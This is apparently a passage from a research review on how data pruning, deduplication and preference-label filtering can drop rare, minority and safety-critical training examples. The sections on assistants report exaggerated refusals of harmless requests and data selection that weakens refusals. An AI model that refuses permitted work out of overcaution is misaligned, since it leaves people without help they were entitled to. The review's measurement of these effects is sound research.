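Farthest-first selection, starting at 5.0, adds the isolated example at 16, which is 11 away, and then the one at −5, which is 10 away. K-means with three clusters instead splits the dense range into thirds, because this reduces the total squared distance more than giving an isolated example its own cluster. The isolated examples join the end clusters, far from the cluster centers.

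| Method | Examples kept | Largest distance to a kept example | Average distance, ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest-first | −5, 5, 16 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Nearest to cluster centers | about 1.4, 5.0, 8.7 | 7.3 | 0.9 |

Farthest-first keeps both isolated examples, while choosing by cluster center drops both. A method that chose cluster centers also did poorly in Sener and Savarese's experiments, and they suggest that it missed the tails of the data. But only one of the three examples farthest-first keeps is ordinary, as the last column shows.

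Methods that select cluster centers don't always drop isolated examples. If the example at 16 were at 25 instead, k-means would give it its own cluster and both methods would keep it. With ten times as many ordinary examples in the same range, it would no longer get its own cluster. Adding ordinary data can therefore cause pruning to drop rare cases.

Farthest-first selection also keeps corrupted files and spam if they are unlike everything else. Sener and Savarese's refined version allows up to one in 10,000 unlabeled examples to stay uncovered, so that a few outliers do not determine which examples are selected. In a pool of a million, those 100 uncovered examples could include every report of a rare hazard.

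### Removing near-duplicates by meaning

Deduplication by meaning, or semantic deduplication, looks for close pairs instead of distant points. The standard method comes from Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*:

1. Embed every example.
2. Group the embeddings with k-means, so that the next step only has to compare examples within a cluster.
3. Treat two examples as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above a threshold.
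4. From each group of duplicates, keep the example least similar to the cluster's center and discard the rest.

NVIDIA offers the method in its data curation software. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports using a similar procedure to remove about 30% of the video data, keeping the highest-resolution copy of each duplicated video.

Abbas and colleagues tested SemDeDup on 440 million captioned images from LAION, a public web collection. Removing 37% of them did not reduce a model's accuracy on ImageNet, and removing half reduced it by less than half a percentage point. Random pruning reduced accuracy much more. Exact repeats can harm training, and *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that texts with the same meaning act more like exact repeats as models become more capable. Removing near-copies may therefore become more important.

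Abbas and colleagues set the similarity threshold for duplicates to reach a target dataset size. To keep 72% of LAION, they treated images as duplicates above a similarity of 0.97. They lowered the threshold to about 0.88 to keep 50%, and to 0.74 to keep 20%. Pairs above the highest threshold are mostly altered versions of one picture, while those above the lowest also include different pictures of similar things. A developer who wants a smaller dataset therefore discards more examples that are not copies.

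### Small details and separate reports

Diversity methods can mishandle a rare case in two ways. The embedding may place it close to ordinary text because the dangerous detail is small, or deduplication may merge distinct reports of the same hazard.

Diversity selection and deduplication can treat a safe instruction and a dangerous one as near-duplicates. Suppose a crude embedding gives each word a vector of equal length, at right angles to all the others, and represents a text as the sum of its word vectors. Two cleaning instructions each contain 40 distinct words and differ in only one. The first says to follow the bleach with water, and the second says to follow it with vinegar, which releases chlorine gas. They share 39 of 40 vectors, so their cosine similarity is 39/40 = 0.975. Real embeddings weight words unequally and may separate the two better. If they don't, farthest-first selection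 is unlikely to keep both instructions, and deduplication at a threshold of 0.95 removes one.

Abbas and colleagues found that, even at strict thresholds, deduplication matched web texts that shared a template and differed in only a few words, such as a place or a name. Removing near-identical advertisements loses little. But separate reports of the same kind of gas leak in six towns may also share a template, and deduplication could leave only one.

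Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, measured how often web documents with high similarity scores are not true duplicates, using GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. The share was 37.5% for pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, 54.5% between 0.95 and 0.96, and 85.0% between 0.90 and 0.92. They argue that a fixed threshold removes specialist technical text in particular, because documents in one field share so much vocabulary.

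Their alternative adds up penalty points over all of a document's close matches and removes the document only if the total exceeds 10. A single match adds at most 8 points, so one match is not enough for removal. This lowered the error rate in the top band to 28.0%. It should help keep an unusual report with one close match, but a report with five could still exceed 10 points and be removed.

Matching by shared wording has the same weakness. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset for image generators, deduplicates with embeddings instead of word overlap because word overlap can remove prompts that share a template but differ in critical details. The templated texts in SemDeDup suggest that embeddings only partly solve this problem.

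Chains of matches make the problem worse. If A matches B and B matches C, a system may group all three even though A and C have little in common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VL-Dedup*, tested a classifier that made no false matches among the labeled pairs in its test set. When they linked all its matches into groups, the groups contained over 7.7 million pairs of records showing different things. Capping group size reduced this to 385 pairs.

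Even when duplicates are grouped correctly, the deleted copies can contain information worth keeping. Keeping only one captioned image from each of 50 sampled groups meant deleting 187 records. Two AI auditors agreed that 70 of these deletions lost a fact, and at least one of them found a loss in 141. Most of the groups consisted of one image with several captions, so the rate may be lower in ordinary web data. But the result matters for SemDeDup, which compares LAION images without their captions. If only one of two copies of a photograph has a caption that warns of a danger, nothing in the method favors keeping that copy.

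### FairDeDup and the choice of survivor

When Abbas and colleagues kept 40% of LAION, their choice of which example to keep from each group of duplicates hardly affected accuracy on ImageNet, which was 66.9% whether they kept the one farthest from the cluster center or a random one. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this freedom to favor underrepresented groups of people.

They first wrote short captions for 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and embedded them. Within each cluster, their method tracks the average similarity between the images kept so far and each caption. For each new group of duplicates, it finds the caption with the lowest average and keeps the image most similar to it. For example, if the photographs of doctors kept so far are least similar to "older woman", the method next keeps the duplicate closest to "older woman". It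 does this separately in each cluster so that extra photographs of female nurses cannot make up for missing female doctors.

Slyman and colleagues trained image-text models on three datasets: the 375 million images still available from LAION-400M, half of those images chosen by SemDeDup, and half chosen by FairDeDup. General accuracy barely differed. They then tested the models on FACET, a set of photographs of people in 52 classes such as occupations. The table shows the gap between two groups in the share of people the model classifies correctly, first averaged over classes and then for the worst class.

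| Groups compared | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 0.104 / 0.303 | 0.113 / 0.346 | 0.109 / 0.298 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 0.100 / 0.354 | 0.112 / 0.342 | 0.105 / 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 0.063 / 0.268 | 0.059 / 0.230 | 0.075 / 0.225 |
| Middle-aged and older | 0.098 / 0.252 | 0.096 / 0.248 | 0.087 / 0.153 |

SemDeDup widened both gender gaps, narrowed the age gaps and had mixed effects on the skin tone gaps. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on every measure except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. In a separate image search test, SemDeDup again increased gender skew. FairDeDup reduced this effect, but its results for age were mixed.

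Slyman and colleagues also measured the effect on the data itself by deduplicating the FACET photographs, which have labels for gender, skin tone and age. People outside the largest gender category made up 32.9% before deduplication, 31.9% after SemDeDup and 32.3% after FairDeDup, giving retention ratios of 0.97 and 0.98. The ratios were 0.98 and nearly 1 for skin tone, and 0.97 and 0.98 for age. The direction was consistent over ten runs, but the losses were much smaller than those from some quality filters.

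The comparison did not include a model trained on a random half of LAION, so having less data may explain some of the change in the gaps. No later study appears to have repeated the test. Liu and colleagues describe FairDeDup but compare their own method with other methods.

FairDeDup can protect only what its user describes. Slyman and colleagues note that the descriptions need not concern people, so a developer could in principle list hazards. But this would work only if the embedding distinguished hazards from their harmless look-alikes and the clustering grouped the two together. FairDeDup can do little to balance photographs of male and female dancers, for example, if they fall into separate clusters.

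### Coverage against difficulty in fine-tuning

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, compared diversity with difficulty in language models. They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions about social situations, common sense and short stories. They kept between 1% and 75% of the training data, choosing the hardest examples by one of five scores:

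- perplexity
- low average confidence in the correct answer during training
- how much that confidence varies
- how much the gradients vary
- how little the question helps the model predict the answer

Random selection often matched or beat the best of these methods. To explain this, Pandia and colleagues grouped the data into clusters and measured how far each selection departed from the original cluster proportions. Larger departures were associated with lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90, and random selection always departed least. They note that this does not establish cause.

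They then tried a simple coverage method, which makes as many clusters as there are examples to keep and draws one example at random from each. It did about as well as random selection on the three question sets. It had more of an advantage on 50,000 examples sampled from Tülu 3, a varied instruction-tuning dataset. The table gives accuracy for the coverage method, then for random selection.

| Test | Keep 1% | Keep 5% | Keep 10% | Keep 25% |
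|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 61.6 / 60.9 | 62.6 / 61.2 | 62.7 / 61.6 | 62.6 / 61.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 48.6 / 47.4 | 48.8 / 48.8 | 49.6 / 48.5 | 48.4 / 48.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 30.5 / 30.8 | 31.8 / 36.5 | 34.9 / 31.1 | 40.2 / 37.5 |

On MMLU, training on 5% of the data, chosen for coverage, scored slightly higher than training on all of it (62.2). On code, random selection was clearly better at 5%. Choosing the hardest examples was risky in very small sets. At 1%, selecting by perplexity scored 11.5 on BBH, compared with 47.4 for random selection. Pandia and colleagues also tried taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster, but this did not help.

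The study measured only accuracy, so it does not show what happened to rare groups, safety-critical examples or minority opinions. Its coverage measure gives the best score to a selection that keeps every cluster's original share, which leaves a rare topic as rare as before. Farthest-first selection is instead designed to leave no example far from a kept one, which increases the share of isolated examples.

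### Topics, stakes and opinions

A selection that covers every topic can still miss the high-stakes examples within a topic. If a developer draws one example at random from each cluster, each member of a cluster of s examples has a 1/s chance of being kept. Keeping 1% of the data this way means that the average cluster has 100 members. An accident report in a cluster of 10 has a 10% chance of being kept, compared with 1% under random pruning. But if the embedding places the report in a cluster with 1,000 advertisements for cleaning products, its chance falls to about 0.1%.

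An audit by topic would probably miss documents that semantic deduplication wrongly removed as copies. *CuraWeb* used entropy to measure how evenly its documents were spread over 26 broad topics. Semantic deduplication removed 19.4% of the documents but changed the entropy only from 4.427 to 4.417 bits, so the balance of topics can stay almost the same while many documents within them disappear. Dharmasiri and colleagues found a weak link between embedding distances and minority groups, which is another reason not to treat topical diversity as a safeguard.

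Opinions are harder still, because opposing views on a question share a subject and most of their vocabulary. "The city should ban cars downtown" and "The city should not ban cars downtown" may be similar enough for deduplication to merge them. In preference data, the two sides may differ only in the label. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 annotators prefer answer A. If a developer deduplicates those records by their text alone, all 100 count as copies. If one is kept at random, it has a 70% chance of favoring A, and either way the remaining data shows no disagreement.

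The effect of deduplication on written opinions depends on how similar their wording is. If 70 supporters of a policy paste the same campaign letter and 30 opponents each write their own, deduplication could leave one letter in favor and 30 against. If the opponents are the ones who send a form letter, it could reduce their 30 letters to one.

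## Safety examples in harm detectors and assistants

A harm detector is a classifier that flags content such as abusive posts, and it can learn only from the harmful examples that pruning leaves. An assistant also learns from the remaining examples when to refuse a request and when refusing would be silly. The most direct evidence on detectors concerns sexist posts, which are usually a small share of the data. One recent study measured how data selection changes assistants' refusals. There is much less evidence on physical hazards in driving and medicine.

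### How a score can single out the harmful class

*Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* used 23,541 online posts for training, 4,676 (19.9%) of which annotators had labeled as sexist. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that developers often turn into classifiers, and averaged each post's scores over three runs. They discarded 5 to 60% of the posts from the easy or the hard end of each ranking and trained new classifiers on the rest.

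One of the scores was EL2N. Another, pointwise V-information (PVI), measures how much the text of a post helps a model predict its label:

PVI(x, y) = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y | no text)

The first probability comes from a model trained on posts and labels, and the second from a model trained on the same labels with the text left blank. A post with a high PVI counts as easy. Without the text, the second model can at best predict each label's frequency, about 0.199 for "sexist" and 0.801 for "not sexist". The highest possible PVI is therefore −log₂ 0.199 ≈ 2.33 for a sexist post, but only 0.32 for a non-sexist one. The five highest scores in the study were about 2.35, and all were for sexist posts.

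The probabilities in this table are invented, and the scores follow from the study's class shares.

| Label of the post | Probability the model gives that label | EL2N | PVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 0.95 | 0.07 | 2.26 |
| Sexist | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Not sexist | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Not sexist | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.42 |

The model misclassifies the sexist post in the second row, so EL2N ranks it as the hardest of the four. But PVI ranks it as easier than the non-sexist post that the model classifies with near certainty. By the same arithmetic, any sexist post that the model gives more than about a 25% chance of being sexist ranks as easier than every non-sexist post. Discarding the easiest posts by PVI is therefore nearly the same as discarding the sexist ones.

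The experiment supports this. Discarding the easiest 20% of posts by PVI removed almost all the sexist posts, a retention ratio near 0. Discarding the hardest posts by EL2N worked about as well as random pruning up to a rate of 25%. At higher rates, it removed most of the sexist posts, and performance fell. Discarding the hardest posts by PVI, or the easiest by EL2N, did not worsen the imbalance.

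Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection*, found that discarding EL2N-hard examples has a similar effect on small image classes. They discarded the 20% of images with the highest EL2N from a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. The minority class kept 58% of its images and the majority class 91%, which gives retention ratios of 0.73 and 1.14 relative to the 80% kept overall. Developers often discard the hardest examples to remove mislabeled ones, so what looks like routine cleaning can cause this loss.

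The researchers studying sexism detection also tried the variance of gradients, which measures how much an example's gradients change during training. They standardized this score within each class, so neither class could rank as easy or hard as a whole. It still gave no reliable gain over random pruning. Discarding more than 30% of the easiest posts by this score significantly reduced performance, whereas random pruning could remove half the posts without a significant effect. Pruning by score here would have risked losing the sexist class for little or no benefit.

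### Pruning inside each class

Several of the same researchers later reported in *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* (Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) that EL2N and PVI pruning can improve sexism detection. They changed the selection policy, discarding either only non-sexist posts or the same proportion of each class. When they pruned both classes, they kept at least 100 posts from each, so the sexist class could not disappear under either policy.

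Without that protection, the earlier result would probably have recurred. The training set had 9,541 posts, 13.3% of them sexist. The average EL2N was 0.79 for sexist posts and 0.13 for the others, so the model gave the correct label an average probability of 44% for sexist posts and 91% for the rest. The average PVI was 1.62 for sexist posts and 0.02 for the others. The sexist posts again looked hard by EL2N and easy by PVI, and a single cutoff could have removed most of them.

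The table shows BERT's macro F1 scores after the researchers used EL2N to discard 30% of the training examples. Macro F1 averages a classifier's performance on the two classes so that the larger one doesn't dominate. The first column of results uses held-out posts from the same collection, and the others use two separate collections, EXIST and EDOS. The last row is a calculated baseline that labels every post non-sexist.

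| What they discarded | Same collection | EXIST | EDOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 |
| Random posts | 63.6 | 36.6 | 48.5 |
| Hardest of both classes | 76.6 | 52.8 | 59.3 |
| Easiest of both classes | 52.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 |
| Easiest sexist, hardest non-sexist | 78.2 | 58.2 | 61.4 |
| Hardest sexist, easiest non-sexist | 66.2 | 36.9 | 50.5 |
| Hardest non-sexist only | 71.2 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
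| Easiest non-sexist only | 61.0 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| (Calling every post non-sexist) | 46.5 | 34.4 | 43.1 |

Discarding the hardest posts of both classes improved scores on all three test sets, but discarding the easiest posts of both greatly lowered them. With PVI in place of EL2N, discarding the easiest 30% of each class gave scores of 46.6, 34.3 and 43.0, all within a tenth of a point of the scores from calling every post non-sexist. About 890 sexist posts remained in the training set, and the class had a retention ratio of 1, but these were the least typical sexist posts, and the classifier apparently could not learn from them what sexism usually looks like. A classifier that flags nothing would still be right about 87% of the time on the collection's own test posts, so accuracy alone would not reveal the failure.

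The second study suggests that losing the easy sexist posts in the first study would have done harm even if the sexist class had kept its share of the data. The loss of that class may therefore not fully explain the drop after discarding the PVI-easy posts.

Part of the gain from pruning may come from the classifier flagging more posts, since the full-data classifier scored only 6 points above the do-nothing baseline on EXIST and so probably flagged very little. Class balance alone can't explain the gains, because removing the easiest non-sexist posts shifts the balance just as much as removing the hardest ones, yet gave a score of 35.1 instead of 61.1. But balance does seem to matter in the deeper cuts. When the researchers removed only the hardest non-sexist posts, in cuts of 15, 30 and 60%, the score on EXIST went from 58.5 to 61.1 to 56.3, while on EDOS it fell from 61.0 to 52.8 to 36.2.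 Sexist posts make up 48% of EXIST and 24% of EDOS, so a classifier that flags too readily loses more on EDOS.

Many of the hard non-sexist posts were sexist sentences that someone had edited slightly to make them harmless while keeping words such as "women". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that such edits teach a model little and blur the boundary between the classes. Yet a detector needs some of these near misses so that it doesn't flag every sentence that mentions women. None of the pruning methods produced a statistically significant gain on HateCheck, a set of test cases written to expose such errors, though average scores on it fell and rose in a similar pattern.

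The hard sexist posts often had spelling mistakes or lacked context. In the first study, the hardest ones by PVI also included implicit sexism, which insults women without an obvious slur. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that pruning may remove subtle or rare forms of sexism. A class quota can't prevent this, because it preserves the number of sexist posts but not their variety. The macro F1 score may still rise, since most test posts are of the common kind.

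### Driving and medical images

No published study of data pruning in driving or medical imaging appears to report what happens to individual rare hazards. The available studies measure average performance, so readers can only guess at the effect on rare cases.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report the closest result in driving in *Are All Data Necessary?*. They lay a grid over the road around the car and count how many recorded positions fall into each cell. They then calculate entropy as for a classifier's predictions, but use each cell's share of the positions instead of a class probability. They favor recordings that raise this entropy. If 99 positions lie in the cell straight ahead and one lies in a cell to the left, the entropy is 0.056. A second position in that left cell raises it to 0.097, while another one straight ahead lowers it slightly. The method therefore discards many recordings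 of a car standing still or driving straight and keeps more of the turns.

The researchers applied the method to a million samples from NuPlan, a public driving dataset, and trained a small model to plan a car's path. The table shows the model's no-collision score in simulated driving, where higher is better. The model scored 94.2 when trained on all the data.

| Share discarded | Entropy method | Random pruning |
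|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| 20% | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| 30% | 94.8 | 84.5 |
| 40% | 94.5 | 89.0 |
| 50% | 89.1 | 84.5 |

The entropy method scored clearly higher than random pruning at the three deeper cuts, but slightly lower at the 10% cut. Liu and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that the method keeps rare trajectories that matter for safety. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because random pruning scored 4.5 points higher after discarding 40% of the data than after discarding 30%, and less data should not help. The researchers tested the model on a general set of driving scenes, so the scores don't measure how it handled rare cases such as a wheelchair user in the road.

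The score also depends only on the car's trajectory. If a child stood at the curb and the car drove straight past, the recording's trajectory would look like thousands of others, so the policy would not prioritize keeping it, even though that recording may be the one that teaches a model to watch the curb.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) labels 90 categories of rare objects and scenes in more than 423,000 frames from 11 driving datasets. Some categories appear fewer than 50 times. Researchers could now run a better test by using these labels to count how many examples of each category a pruning method keeps.

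*Evolution-aware VAriance (EVA) Coreset Selection for Medical Image Classification* (Hong and Zhang, 2024) compared several difficulty scores with random pruning. The table gives accuracy after keeping the 10% of images that ranked highest on each score. EVA, the paper's own method, selects images whose prediction errors vary most, both early and late in training.

| Images | All data | Random | EL2N | Forgetting | Entropy | EVA |
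|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 77.7 | 68.0 | 10.6 | 36.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 |
| Pneumonia | 97.3 | 92.8 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 71.5 | 94.3 |
| Abdominal organs | 91.8 | 81.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 59.9 | 83.1 |

Selecting the hardest images by EL2N worked very badly at this pruning level, as it had for small sets of text and ordinary photographs. Accuracy on pneumonia was 26.2%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Much of the loss disappears when more data is kept. With 70% of the skin images, accuracy was 74.4% with EL2N and 73.4% with random pruning.

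These are overall accuracies, so they don't show whether accuracy fell more for the rarer skin diseases than for the common ones. The organ-image results are irrelevant to this question because the task there is to name the organ, not to find a disease. Hong and Zhang warn that accuracy under extreme pruning may be too low for medical diagnosis.

Some developers of medical models already prune data in a way that should protect rare patterns. *HERO* (2026), which presents a model for microscope images of tissue, grouped 1.126 billion image tiles into clusters, capped the large clusters and kept the small ones, which left 500 million tiles. The clusters are based on visual features rather than diagnoses, so a rare cancer that looks much like healthy tissue could still lose most of its tiles.

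Some papers use "pruning" to mean removing parameters from trained models rather than examples from the training data. *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* and *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) both found that this kind of pruning hurts performance on rare diseases most, but their results are not evidence about data pruning.

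### How few safety examples change an assistant

An assistant's refusals can depend on a small part of its training data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, using early open models that had no safety training. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

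When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained without added safety examples, researchers checked its answers to 50 malicious instructions by hand and found 44 unsafe. A separate model rated how harmful the answers were, and the ratings began to fall with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the training data. With 500 to 1,000, the answers became much less harmful.

General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a yes/no question test, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. This is reassuring for developers who want to add safety data, but it also means they can't rely on a benchmark like this to detect when pruning has removed that data.

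Too many safety examples caused a different problem, exaggerated caution. The researchers asked 50 harmless questions containing alarming words, such as where to shoot a photo. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples was overcautious in response to more than half of them. Pruning that keeps too many safety examples can therefore do harm as well.

| Retention ratio for refusals | Refusals kept | Share of the kept data |
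|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 50 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 200 | 9.8% |

In the last row, refusals make up about the same share as the 9.1% in the experiment's most cautious model. It is unclear whether the share or the number of refusals matters more, because Bianchi and colleagues increased both together. They also added examples to a fixed base rather than pruning a mixed pool, so the experiment shows how sensitive a model can be to safety data, but not what any particular pruning score would remove.

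The researchers also trained some models on questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the corresponding instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often. Pruning that kept the questions and discarded the instructions could therefore make an assistant less safe even if the number of refusals stayed the same.

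More recent results also suggest that removing most of a safety dataset can do little harm if the right examples remain. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 examples, chosen with a method designed for safety training, made models about as safe as the full set of 40,000. Selecting examples by keywords took 21,566 to get similar results, and using a language model as judge took 5,616. General scores such as perplexity and quality are not designed to find the right examples for safety.

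Ordinary examples also affect refusals. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), earlier researchers selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. After they fine-tuned a model on these, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples. A developer could therefore keep every refusal in the dataset and still weaken an assistant's safety through the choice of ordinary examples.

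### What selection did to refusals

In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) tested whether methods meant to reduce training data also change an assistant's behavior. They assembled about 300,000 pairs of instructions and answers, covering conversation, mathematics, code and refusals. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on parts of this pool, three times for each method. The methods were online, meaning that they scored examples during training, so the scores could change with the model. The model, training settings and number of tokens stayed the same, and only the choice of examples differed.

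Besides random selection, they compared three common approaches. Loss-based selection keeps the answers that the current model predicts worst. Quality-based selection uses an outside judge, a reward model or a set of rules to rate features such as clarity, completeness, grammar and compliance with policy. Diversity-based selection picks answers to cover the different regions of an embedding space. The table shows the main results for a budget of 10% of the pool's tokens.

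| Measure | Random | Loss | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 67.9 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 69.4 |
| Refusal of harmful requests (%) | 81.2 | 76.9 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Refusal of harmless requests (%) | 9.6 | 11.3 | 14.4 | 10.4 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 184 | 202 | 207 | 189 |
| Error from agreeing with the user (%) | 24.7 | 28.5 | 26.8 | 25.4 |

The models trained with loss-based and quality-based selection differ by less than a point in task score, but the loss-based model failed to refuse 23.1% of harmful requests, compared with 14.9% for the quality-based model and 18.8% for the model trained with random selection. A developer who chose between the loss-based and quality-based methods on task score would have missed this difference.

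Quality-based selection made the model refuse about 50% more harmless requests than random selection did. The gap between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests gives a rough idea of how well it tells the two apart. This gap was 71.6 percentage points for random selection, 71.9 for diversity, 70.7 for quality and 65.6 for loss. Quality-based selection therefore seems to have made the model more cautious in general without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Loss-based selection made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than random selection did.

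Zeng and colleagues also labeled features of the selected examples and calculated each feature's "enrichment ratio," which is the same as the retention ratio.

| Feature of the example | Loss | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.07 |
| Refusal wording | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Agreement with the user's premise | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.06 |

Loss-based and quality-based selection both increased the share of refusal wording in the selected data. Compared with random selection, quality-based selection led to more refusals of harmful requests, but loss-based selection led to fewer. Zeng and colleagues argue that the features of the selected data predict which way a model's behavior will change. This holds for answer length, but not for refusals of harmful requests under loss-based selection.

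One likely reason is that the label for refusal wording covers direct refusals, partial compliance and redirecting the user to something else. Partial compliance with a dangerous request may teach a model to comply. Another likely reason is that a model that already refuses most harmful requests can easily predict a stock refusal, so the refusals with a high loss would be unusual. Zeng and colleagues expect loss-based selection to favor ambiguous cases and uncommon ways of refusing. Training on ambiguous cases could increase refusals of harmless requests without strengthening refusals of clearly harmful ones. These explanations are consistent with the results, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

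### What counts as a good refusal

The results of quality-based selection depend on what the score rewards. Suppose an instruction dataset contains two refusals. In one, the assistant rightly declines to explain how to poison a relative. In the other, it withholds safety advice by declining to tell a worried parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A quality score could treat these refusals in at least three ways.

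| What the score rewards | Refusing the poisoner | Refusing the parent |
|---|---|---|
| A complete answer to the request | Discarded | Discarded |
| Caution about dangerous subjects | Kept | Kept |
| Helping unless the request is harmful | Kept | Discarded |

Only the last score separates the two, and it requires a judge that accounts for what the user is likely to do with the answer. The increase in both kinds of refusal under quality-based selection most resembles the second row. A score that rewarded completeness and ignored policy might have produced a less cautious model. The figures from Zeng and colleagues therefore describe one version of quality scoring, and a developer with a different rubric can't assume that refusals will increase.

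The preference for long answers may also affect which refusals pruning keeps. A refusal that explains the danger and offers a safe alternative would probably score higher than a curt one. That could help users, but it would reduce the variety of refusals in the data.

### How far the refusal results reach

Zeng and colleagues combine all the behavioral changes into a single drift score, but the reported values seem inconsistent with the score's definition. The formula divides the change in each behavior by that behavior's spread across random seeds (repeated runs that differ only by chance), squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. With equal weights, the score can't be smaller than the contribution of any one behavior. Loss-based selection changed harmful refusal by 4.3 points and has a reported drift of 0.42, so the spread for harmful refusal would have to be at least 4.3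 / 0.42 ≈ 10 points, more than twice the change itself. Quality-based selection changed refusals of harmless requests by 4.8 points and has a drift of 0.36, which would imply a spread of at least 13 points around an average of 9.6%.

Spreads that large would make the differences in refusal meaningless. More probably, the researchers scaled the score in a way the formula doesn't show, since the task scores varied by only 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs. The separate refusal rates are a better guide than the summary score. But the main table gives no spread for those rates, and each method had only three runs, so small differences, such as the 1.1 points between random and diversity-based selection, may be due to chance.

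All the reported rates come from one model, and others may react differently. *DataShield* (2026), which presents a method for ranking ordinary examples by how much they threaten safety, fine-tuned several models on Alpaca. Llama 3 showed no obvious loss of safety, while Qwen2.5 became much less safe. Zeng and colleagues call for tests on other models before anyone draws broad conclusions. As of December 2026, no independent replication of their study appears to exist.

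A selection can contain more refusals than a random one yet cover fewer dangers. Suppose a dataset includes 1,000 refusals, 990 about common subjects such as weapons and drugs and 10 about mixing swimming pool chemicals. A developer keeps 10% of the dataset using a score that gives refusals a retention ratio of 1.47, the figure for quality-based selection. Each refusal then has an average 14.7% chance of being kept. If that chance is the same for every refusal, the probability of losing all 10 about pool chemicals is 0.853¹⁰, or about 20%, compared with 35% under random pruning. If the score is higher for the polished, familiar refusals that are plentiful for common subjects, the developer could lose all 10 almost every time and still keep 147 refusals, compared with the 100 expected under random pruning.

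The overall refusal rate would probably not reveal the loss either, because a test set of harmful requests contains mostly common ones. If 1% of the test requests concerned pool chemicals and the model went from refusing all of them to refusing none, the overall rate would drop by one percentage point. To detect the loss, a developer would have to label the refusal examples by hazard, count how many of each remain after pruning, and test the assistant on each hazard separately.

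## Agreement and margin filters on preference data

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and developers commonly treat disagreement as a sign of a bad label. They use four kinds of filter to remove it from preference data:

- Under majority labeling, several annotators compare the answers and the developer records only the answer most of them chose.
- An agreement filter discards a pair unless a set number of annotators chose the same answer.
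- A margin filter scores both answers, subtracts one score from the other, and discards pairs with a small gap.
- A contradiction filter discards a pair, or flips its label, if a reward model gives the higher reward to the answer the annotator rejected.

The last two work with only one human label per pair, which is the usual situation. *ResponseRank* (2025) simulates this by drawing one of four annotations at random for each comparison. It also ignores ties, a routine step that removes every judgment that two answers are equally good, which here made up 26% of the annotations.

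### Five annotators and a one-in-five minority

Suppose that on some set of questions 20% of people hold a minority view, and that five people drawn at random judge each question. The number of minority judgments, k, has the probability

P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(5−k),

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five.

| Minority judgments | Probability | Majority label | If four of five must agree |
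|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | Majority view | Kept |
| 1 | 41.0% | Majority view | Kept |
| 2 | 20.5% | Majority view | Discarded |
| 3 | 5.1% | Minority view | Discarded |
| 4 | 0.6% | Minority view | Kept |
| 5 | 0.03% | Minority view | Kept |

If 80% of annotators prefer one response and five annotators label each question independently, the minority view becomes the majority label in 5.8% of cases. Requiring at least four of the five to agree discards 25.6% of the questions and leaves the minority label on 0.9% of the rest. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, an 80% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.4. Training on majority labels raises the gap to 2.8, and the four-of-five rule raises it to 4.7.

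Keeping the individual judgments helps only partly. The four-of-five rule keeps 44% of minority judgments, compared with 74% of all judgments on these questions, a retention ratio of 0.59. It also discards more questions when the public is more divided, removing 58% of those where the minority is 40% of the public and 2% of those where it is 5%.

Using more annotators per question makes majority labels less representative. The share of labels that record the minority view falls from 20% with one annotator to 10.4% with three and 5.8% with five.

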